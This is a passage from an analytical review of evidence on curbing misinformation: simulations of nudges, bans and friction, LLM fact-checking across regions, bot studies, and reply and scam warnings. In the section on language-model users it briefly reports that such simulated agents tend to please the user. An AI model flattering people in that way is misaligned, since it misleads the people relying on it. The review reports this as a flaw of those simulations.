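Ofcom could give people a quiz, a label or both because it had built the feed itself. Outsiders cannot switch measures on and off across a working platform, and even Facebook's own trial of its COVID-19 screen could not measure onward spread. Laboratory feeds are easier to control, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that participants know they are in an experiment and that a mock-up lacks a real platform's scale. A simulation avoids these problems by replacing people with rules, but its results depend on how well those rules represent people's behaviour.

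### A model of election rumours

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated several measures on Twitter, separately and together. They started with 1.04 billion posts about the 2020 American election. With partner organisations, they identified 430 false or misleading stories and wrote search terms for each. They then looked for bursts of rapid growth and kept the 454 events that their model could reproduce. These events contained 10.5 million posts.

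The model divides each event into five-minute steps. If *y*ₜ is the number of posts in step *t* and *v*ₜ is the current level of interest, which the team calls virality, then

*E*[*y*ₜ] = exp(*α* + *βv*ₜ₋₁)

*v*ₜ = *v*ₜ₋₁ × *δ*e^(−*λt*) + *x*ₜ₋₁

where *x*ₜ₋₁ is the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who posted in step *t* − 1. The other terms are:

- *α*, the ordinary level of discussion
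- *β*, how strongly interest leads to new posts
- *δ*, the share of interest that survives from one step to the next
- *λ*, how much faster interest fades as the event gets older

Each post therefore raises interest by the size of its audience, interest leads to more posts, and the process slows as people move on. The team estimated the four values separately for each event, then replayed the events from their opening minutes, drawing follower counts from the accounts that had actually posted at each stage.

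The replays produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real total, so the model can reproduce an event in which nobody intervenes. Without Twitter's help, the team could not test whether it can also predict how an event responds to a warning or a ban.

### One measure at a time

Each measure changes one part of the formula. Removal sets *y* to zero after a chosen time. A "circuit breaker", such as ending algorithmic recommendation, multiplies *v* by a constant. A nudge reduces every poster's follower count by a percentage, as if that share of the audience had become immune.

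| Measure | Fall in total posts | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9 to 94.4 |
| Remove everything after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7 to 59.2 |
| Cut virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% | 39.4 to 49.8 |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 5% | 15.2% | 3.0 to 24.3 |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1 to 33.5 |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 20% | 40.3% | 34.0 to 45.1 |
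| Nudge that cuts sharing by 40% | 55.6% | 50.9 to 59.0 |

The removal figures assume that the platform catches every event. Recall matters more than speed here, because if the platform caught one event in five, even removal within 30 minutes would cut posts by only about 19%, less than a 10% nudge that reaches everyone would.

The 10% cut in virality is larger than it sounds because *v* adds up logarithms. If the latest posters have a million followers between them, the logarithm is 13.8. Taking 10% off leaves 12.4, which is the logarithm of about 250,000. This is equivalent to hiding the posts from three quarters of their audience, which explains how a 10% cut can have four fifths of the effect of deleting everything at the same moment.

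### Why a small nudge compounds

A 10% nudge cuts posts by 26.4% because it acts again at every round of sharing. To see this in a simplified version of the formula, suppose that the posts in each round depend only on the previous round's audience, and that *β* is 0.75, a value chosen here to give an answer near the published one.

The nudge shrinks the first audience to 90% of its normal size, so the next round has 0.9^0.75, or 92.4%, of its normal number of posts. With fewer posts and another 10% cut from the nudge, the next audience is 0.9 × 0.924, or 83.2%, of normal. The following round then has 0.832^0.75, or 87.1%, of its normal posts, and the round after that has 83.3%. The number of posts eventually settles at 0.9³, or 72.9%, of normal, a fall of 27%.

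The effects of larger nudges compound less. In the published results, the 5% nudge has an effect three times its own size and the 40% nudge only 1.4 times, partly because no measure can remove more than 100% of the posts.

The model also leaves out habituation, so it probably overstates a nudge's effect over time. The result also depends on the size of that effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues took reductions of 10% to 20% as realistic, based on earlier experiments, but the 1.8% fall in Meta's trial of accuracy prompts would compound to perhaps 6%.

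### Two combinations

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then combined the measures in a modest package and an aggressive one:

| | Modest | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 10% | 20% |
| Events that trigger a circuit breaker | 5% | 10% |
| Cut in virality for those events | 10% | 20% |
| Delay before the circuit breaker | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Removal | 20% of those events, after 4 hours | 20% of those events, after 2 hours |
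| Accounts that Twitter had already removed | Stay banned | Stay banned |
| Ban after involvement in three false stories | Verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers | Verified accounts and those with over 50,000 followers |
| **Fall in total posts** | **53.3%** (48.2 to 58.2) | **63.0%** (58.4 to 66.9) |

The nudge accounts for much of the reduction in both packages. Alone, it would achieve 26.4 of the 53.3 points in the modest package and 40.3 of the 63.0 in the aggressive one. The modest nudge leaves 73.6% of posts, and the other measures cut that remainder by about 37%, compared with about 38% after the aggressive nudge. So nearly all of the aggressive package's extra benefit comes from doubling the nudge, even though the package also tightens every other setting.

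Circuit breakers and removal, which depend on spotting a false story quickly, contribute the least. In the modest package they apply to 5% of events, so even eliminating those events would cut posts by only about 5%. The rest of the reduction must come from banning accounts.

The bans' contribution is unclear because the paper's main estimate is inconsistent. Twitter had removed 1,504 of the accounts by early 2021, and the paper reports that excluding them cuts posts by 30%, with an 89% interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. An interval that holds 89% of the simulated results must contain their median, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The middle of the interval is about 16%, close to the effect of a 5% nudge, but the paper compares the bans to a 10% nudge, which fits 30% better. The safest reading is that the effect is between 10% and 30%. A rule banning verified accounts after three false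 stories has a separate estimate of 12.7% (2.3% to 23%).

The modest package's simulated 53.3% cut in posts is smaller than the sum of its measures' separate effects, which is at least 60 percentage points with either figure for the existing bans. If each measure removes its usual share of the posts the others leave, the package would cut posts by about 49% with the 16% figure for the bans and by about 57% with the 30% figure. The simulated cut falls between the two.

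### What the model takes for granted

This result was almost inevitable because the formula doesn't allow for one measure changing how people respond to another. A simulated person who has just seen a warning is as open to the nudge as anyone else. The simulation therefore can't test the overlap between measures that Ofcom's trial suggested.

The model also contains no true posts. Every circuit breaker applies to a false story, so the simulated detector has low recall but never flags a true post, and the nudge affects only misinformation. If the nudge also cut the sharing of true posts by 1%, and true posts spread in the same way, that loss would compound to about 3%, just as the reduction in false posts compounds. On a feed of 1,000,000 posts with 1% false, a 10% nudge would then prevent about 2,600 false posts and about 30,000 true ones.

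Friction does have side effects in real use. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unpublished trial in which Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, added questions to its form for reporting suspicious people. Racial profiling in the reports fell by 75%, but people abandoned 50% more reports, some of which may have been worth making.

The three-strikes rule is an especially crude detector. It counts any account that appears in the data for three false stories, and the data were collected using search terms, so a verified journalist who corrected three rumours could be banned along with the people who spread them.

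Finally, the model treats each event separately, so people who never see one rumour can't pass on another instead. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested what happens when they can. They extended SimSoM, an open-source model in which simulated accounts follow one another, write posts and reshare what appears in their feeds, and fitted it to 819,952 Italian tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. A post counted as low quality if it linked to a site with a poor reliability rating. Software ranked the accounts that spread most of this material, and the team banned the top five partway through the simulation.

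Under the best ranking method, deleting the five accounts' later posts from a finished run lowered the daily share of low-quality posts by 7.5 percentage points. When the team banned the accounts during the run, so that everyone else could react, the share fell by 5.9 points. The remaining accounts had reshared other low-quality posts, which cancelled about 21% of the expected benefit, compared with 12% under the second-best method. Two simpler methods, one of which just counted reposts, barely lowered the share either way, so the choice of accounts mattered far more than the reaction to the bans.

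Some of that reaction is built into the model, because its accounts act at a rate set largely in advance. An account that can't reshare one post reshares another, whereas a real person might log off.

### A simulation in which friction does little

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, reached a much less hopeful result for nudges. They followed 37 popular articles on Twitter that professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Within 48 hours of publication, they also asked about 90 Americans per article whether it was true. By combining these answers with estimates of users' politics, they could estimate how many of the people who might have seen an article were likely to believe it. They then simulated measures and counted how many of these likely believers still saw the article:

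| Measure, applied immediately | Assumed effect on each person | Average fall in exposure of likely believers |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before retweeting | 75% less likely to retweet | up to 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | 25% less likely to retweet, 17% less likely to believe | up to 22.4% |
| Mild reduction in visibility | 25% less likely to see the tweet | up to 21.7% |
| Strong reduction in visibility | 75% less likely to see the tweet | up to 68.2% |

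Most of the label's effect comes directly from the assumed 17% drop in belief. Without that drop, a 25% fall in retweeting reduces exposure by only about 6.5%. In Bak-Coleman's model, a 20% nudge has an effect twice its size, whereas here a 75% cut in retweets has an effect less than a quarter of its size.

The two simulations differ in which posts the nudge affects. Tokita and colleagues apply friction only to retweets, but accounts with many followers often shared these articles first, so a large audience had the article before anyone could retweet it. Bak-Coleman's nudge shrinks the audience of every post, including the first, so it is more like a mild reduction in visibility than a screen shown before sharing, such as TikTok's.

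Tokita's simulation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all of an account's followers see what it shares. If fewer did, later retweets would reach more new people, and stopping them would matter more. It is still the better guide to the effect of a confirmation screen. The 75% assumption is generous compared with the 24% in TikTok's test.

Delay weakens all of these measures. The average false article reached half of its likely believers within three hours. Strongly reducing an article's visibility prevented at least 60% of their exposure if it began within an hour, but 25% or less if it began after more than ten hours. Most Community Notes would appear far too late to prevent much of this exposure.

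### Friction that teaches

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) uses a model from the University of Copenhagen to test whether friction improves what people share or only reduces the amount. The paper was first published as a preprint, and a journal version followed in 2025. The model also builds on SimSoM and has 1,000 simulated accounts. Each time an account acts, it is equally likely to write a new post or reshare one of the 15 posts in its feed. Every post has scores between 0 and 1 for its quality and for how engaging it is, and accounts normally favour engaging posts when they reshare.

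Friction stops a reshare with probability *f*. An account that has met friction before may also have learned from it, and with probability *ℓ* it chooses its next reshare by quality instead of by how engaging the post is.

Friction alone reduced resharing but didn't change average quality. When accounts also learned, stopping 10% of reshares was enough to raise average quality to about 0.41 if they applied the lesson half the time and to 0.47, a gain of more than a third, if they always did. More friction didn't help, because it also stopped accounts from sharing the good posts they had learned to recognise.

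Both results follow from the set-up. The model draws quality and engagement independently and places friction at random, so the reshares that friction stops are no worse on average than the rest. Friction aimed by a detector at low-quality posts would raise average quality without any learning, but the team did not simulate that. The team proposed untargeted friction partly because it needs no software to classify posts. A little friction is enough because nearly every account eventually meets the prompt, and in the model the lesson from one encounter never fades. Real training may wear off, in which case the platform would have to repeat it.

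The team wants to test the idea in the field with short quizzes about a platform's rules, shown when people are about to share or like a post. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* still described this as the next step, with simulated platforms as a fallback if no company agreed to take part. No results seem to have appeared since.

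### Language models as users

Newer simulations replace the formulas with large language models that play the users. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to check a feed in which 10% of the posts were false. In the first, an AI fact-checker removed posts that it was at least 90% sure were false. In the second, the simulated users wrote and rated notes. The third combined the two. Unlike Bak-Coleman's model, this one allows for false accusations. With GPT-4o, the fact-checker alone had 22% precision and 64% recall, the notes alone had 46% precision and 45% recall, and the combination had 74% precision and 56% recall.

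The combination looks better than its parts, but it also let the fact-checker take down a post with a note when it was only 70% sure. The effect on users' behaviour is also less clear. Among the simulated users run on GPT-4o, false posts attracted 3.4% of all shares, likes and comments both without any checking and with both kinds. The figure fell from 3.3% to almost zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rose slightly with DeepSeek-V3.

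There was also little misinformation to prevent, since the simulated GPT-4o users shared false posts only twice in total without any checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes these models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims, which is a serious flaw when they stand in for people who do share them. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* describes other recurring faults of such simulations, including a lack of human diversity and a tendency to please the user.

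The most careful recent example tests ways to promote news rather than curb falsehoods. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran 13,835 simulated users through feeds of 40 real tweets. Adding two verified news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the users' actions, and moving the same two posts to the top raised it to 40.8%. It is hard to believe that real people would direct two fifths of their actions at two posts in 40. The simulated users read the whole feed at once and may give too much weight to whatever comes first. Li and colleagues found that the direction and relative size of the effects matched those in an experiment with people, but this comparison covered only adding the posts, not moving them to the top.

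## Whether results carry over between subjects, languages and platforms

In the MOSAIC simulation, the effect of fact-checking depended on which language model simulated the users. Real people's responses to fact-checking may vary just as much between countries and subjects, and a detector that works on one kind of post may fail on another.

### Detectors on unfamiliar posts

*SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reviewed 248 well-cited papers on detecting misinformation with machine learning. Of the papers that gave performance figures, about 70% reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. But many of the systems detect signals that stand in for falsehood. Every system that judged whole news articles relied on such signals, for example strongly negative language, a clickbait headline or resemblance to a known rumour. One study trained a classifier to spot unreliable news sites from technical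 features such as their web hosting. All the reliable sites in its training list were still online, but only 34% of the unreliable ones were, so the classifier could have scored well by learning which sites had shut down.

Most tests would not expose this kind of mistake. In 42% of the papers on news articles, researchers trained a classifier on one topic, such as the 2016 American presidential election, and tested it on other texts about the same topic. Two of the studies of news sites tried their systems on live data, and both reported large drops in performance. One likely reason is that most websites carry no news.

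Xiao and Mayer measured the loss by re-running a neural network from 2021. All the true articles in its main dataset came from the news agency Reuters, so the network might have learned to recognise Reuters' house style. To test this, they collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, all presumed true. They made half of each set false by changing names, reversing verbs and altering statistics, which left the style intact.

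| Articles tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main dataset, 45,000 articles | 99.5% |
| Second dataset, 804 articles on the Syrian war | 52.1% |
| New Reuters articles, all true | 72.7% |
| New York Times articles, all true | 67.3% |
| Reuters articles, half of them altered | 50.7% |
| New York Times articles, half of them altered | 49.2% |

On the Syrian articles, labelling every article true would have scored 53%. The network classified 71% of the unaltered New York Times articles and 73.5% of the altered ones as true, so it couldn't tell them apart. In a hybrid system, this detector would put warnings on 29% of the true articles and 27% of the false ones, which is no better than showing warnings at random. The same breakdown for Reuters is inconsistent with the accuracy on the unaltered articles, so only the overall Reuters figures are usable.

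This result comes from one network, and the new texts were excerpts of 100 to 300 words. Large language models work differently, but they can also lose accuracy outside the test set, as the two models in the study of cancer posts on Reddit probably did.

Writing style may also be a weaker clue now that software can produce false articles in any style. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describe a study in which researchers used a public language model to write 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. They conclude from another experiment that wording alone is not a reliable sign of whether a short text is accurate.

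### Regions and languages

To check a claim, a language model needs the relevant facts from its training or from a search, and these are easier to get for some parts of the world than for others. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 600 statements, half of them false, with 100 from each of six regions. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. The researchers grouped Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North.

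| Model | North, from memory | South, from memory | North, with Wikipedia | South, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0% | 75.3% | 88.3% | 72.0% |

Access to Wikipedia widened the gap for Claude and Llama. It also made GPT-4o and Claude much more hesitant. Claude answered "unclear" 285 times with Wikipedia and 49 times without it.

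Suppose a hybrid system shows a warning only when the model answers "false". Working from memory, Claude made 91 errors. Of these, 6 would have put a warning on a true statement, 55 would have left a false statement without one, and 30 would have changed nothing because Claude called a true statement "unclear". The team did not break these errors down by region, but if the pattern is similar everywhere, people in the Global South would mainly get fewer warnings rather than more mistaken ones.

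When the team gave the models the right article for each statement, accuracy rose to at least 97% in every region and the gap almost disappeared. For false statements, the article was a fact-check by the news agency AFP. The models could use a fact-check from any region, but often lacked the facts without one. For Latin American statements, Claude was right 82% of the time from memory, 40% with Wikipedia and 98% with the article. Meta's plan to end its fact-checking programme in Latin America could therefore make automated checking there harder too.

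These models date from 2024. Newer ones contain more information and can search the whole web, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the gap could persist wherever reliable local sources are scarce.

Coelho and colleagues compared regions, but they cite evidence that language matters too. Quelle and Bovet found that models checked claims more accurately in English, even when the original claim was in another language. A platform could translate posts before checking them, but translation can lose the irony or local references needed to understand a post. Much of the evidence on detectors also covers only English, including every paper Xiao and Mayer reviewed.

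### Differences in how people respond

Accuracy prompts have been tested most broadly, in 16 countries and on both sides of American politics, though they did not help everywhere. Warning labels outperformed accuracy prompts in the American experiment by Gollwitzer and colleagues, but the order was reversed in the trial in Kenya and Nigeria. Since these experiments also used different posts and designs, it isn't clear that the country caused the reversal.

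Evidence by subject is weaker. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, sorted earlier studies by subject and by whether they found a significant effect. By their count, labels and other ways of informing people had a significant effect in five of eight studies on politics, two of three on health, and the only one on climate change. Their list includes no studies of financial misinformation, and it is unreliable because it records Bak-Coleman's simulation as finding no significant effect, although nudges clearly reduced posts in that model. Even a correct count would not show whether labels work better on one subject, because significance depends on a study's size as well as its effect.

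Facebook's COVID-19 screen cut views of misinformation more among health links than among links in general. But the screen also appeared on a larger share of health links, so this isn't a fair comparison between subjects.

### Accounts that no nudge can reach

Karami and colleagues also examined how bots and people responded to Twitter's own measures, which matters because a nudge has no effect on an automated account. They collected 268,280 American posts from 2011 to 2021 that matched 81 false claims about cancer, and used a classifier to find posts that supported the claims. They then used Botometer to estimate how likely each account was to be automated. On average across several cut-off scores, bots made up 48.5% of the accounts and produced 59.1% of the activity.

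If those shares are right, a nudge that cut people's posting of cancer misinformation by 24% would cut total posting of it by only about 10%. But the share of bots is above the range of 0.86% to 45% that Karami and colleagues report from earlier studies, and a tool that mistakes busy people for bots would inflate that share. A nudge could also reach people who see a bot's post and are about to pass it on.

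The team compared the monthly numbers of bots and people spreading cancer misinformation before and after Twitter began removing malicious accounts (February 2017), reducing the visibility of suspicious ones (June 2018) and labelling misleading posts (September 2020). The number of bots fell by 84%, 87% and 72% respectively. The number of people did not change significantly after any of the three measures.

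After Twitter began labelling posts, the number of people spreading cancer misinformation fell by an estimated 48%, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 85% to a rise of 86%. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether labelling had an effect. Twitter's labels focused on subjects such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election, so few of these cancer posts are likely to have carried one. The study therefore tests whether labelling some subjects makes people more careful about others, not whether a label on a post works.

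The figures for bots have problems too. Botometer could score only 67% of the accounts. Another 14% were missing because Twitter had suspended them, so the comparison leaves out many of the accounts most directly affected by removal. There was also no control group, so anything else that discouraged bots in those years would look like an effect of Twitter's measures.

### Asking people to reconsider an insult

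The largest published trial of a similar design targeted offensive language. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked at Twitter at the time, ran it there and reported it in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). When a user pressed "Reply", a classifier scored the text for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If the score was high enough, a screen showed the text and let the user send, edit or delete it. Over six weeks in early 2021, the team randomly assigned 219,052 users either to see these screens or to post as usual.

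People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the six weeks, users in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in their total number of replies. One reason the overall effect was modest is that the screen could reach only about a third of offensive replies, presumably in part because Twitter showed it to each user at most twice a day.

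Many revisions also failed to make the reply less offensive. In a sample of 100, the team judged 37 less offensive than the original, 60 equally offensive and 3 worse. In 18 of the 100, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The team counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the screen, so some disguised insults may have been counted as improvements. If all of them were, they would account for up to about 1.3 of the 6.4 points.

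The prompt had some effect beyond the prompted reply. In the treatment group, 12.9% fewer people went on to write a fifth offensive reply. Other users' answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% against 3.1%). But people became more likely to send their reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt, as with Facebook's COVID-19 warning.

Twitter's detector had a much easier task than a misinformation detector. Readers can usually recognise an insult from the words and the post it answers, but they often can't tell from the words whether a claim is true. Twitter's team asked five people to judge each of 1,929 flagged replies, and the majority agreed with the classifier on 95% of them. That precision already allows for the base rate, because the replies came from the live platform.

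Users also face a different decision when they share a false story than when they post an insult. Someone who writes an insult in anger usually knows that it is rude and can reword it, but someone sharing a false story may believe it and can only share it or not. Sharing therefore has no equivalent to the 22% of replies that people revised, only to the 9% that they cancelled.

Prompts that interrupt people before they post have reduced the targeted behaviour on Facebook, TikTok and Twitter, with very different content. This suggests that the nudge can work on more than one platform. The results are much weaker evidence about automated judgements of truth, because none of the three companies' software judged whether posts were true. Using the same prompt against false investment tips, for example, would assume that a classifier can recognise them on a real feed and that people would hold back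 a tempting tip as readily as an angry reply. Katsaros and colleagues expected their results to vary with the detector's accuracy, and with language and culture.

### When to interrupt, and how much

In *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of the prompt in a phone keyboard. They asked 575 people in the UK to answer provocative messages in imitations of WhatsApp and Twitter. Software scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.6 triggered a warning. The warning came either during typing or after the person pressed "send". In half of the versions, it also blocked typing or sending for 30 seconds.

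The warnings reduced toxicity in every version, while scores in a control group hardly changed. Messages scored 0.15 lower for toxicity when the warning came during typing than when it came after "send" with no delay. Adding a 30-second delay to the later warning removed this difference, but people found it annoying.

Part of the advantage of warning during typing may come from how the team measured it. They compared the score that triggered the warning with the score of the message the person sent. When the warning appears during typing, the first score is for an unfinished message, and the rest of the sentence can lower the score even if the person ignores the warning. For example, "I hate you leaving so early" probably scores as less toxic than "I hate you". People were also more likely to revise a message when the warning came after they pressed "send" or included the delay, though those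 versions didn't reduce toxicity the most.

In interviews with 17 participants, some disliked the idea of software reading drafts they never meant to send. They also found interruptions more disruptive in private chats, where people reply quickly and friends may swear at each other without offence. People may therefore tolerate a prompt less in private messages, even if it succeeded on public posts.

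### Scam warnings on WhatsApp

WhatsApp's encryption means that only the phones in a conversation can read its messages, so a detector has to run on the phone. Scam Alert, which Meta (2026) described in August during a limited test, does this. Users who turn it on download a small classifier trained on patterns in scam conversations that other users have reported. It checks messages from people outside their contacts and, if one looks like a scam, shows a warning that the sender can't see. The user can then block the sender, report the chat, continue it or mark it as trusted, which removes the warning permanently. WhatsApp was rolling the feature out in December (Pogorelec, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*).

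Encryption also limits what Meta can learn about the warnings. It receives only counts of the warnings and of the actions people take, added up across many users and with random noise included. Meta intends to estimate the false positive rate from those actions. But someone who marks a chat as trusted may be correcting a mistake or may have fallen for a convincing scam, and the two look the same in the totals. Scams that the classifier misses don't appear in the counts, so Meta can't use them to measure recall.

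Scam Alert's design would not transfer easily to rumours. It ignores messages from contacts, but false stories often come from friends and relatives. Scams also tend to follow familiar scripts, whereas judging a rumour requires up-to-date facts that a small classifier on a phone won't have, and an ordinary web search would send part of the message off the phone. A phone could instead compare messages with a downloaded list of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. That would keep the text private, but it would protect people least in places with few fact-checkers.
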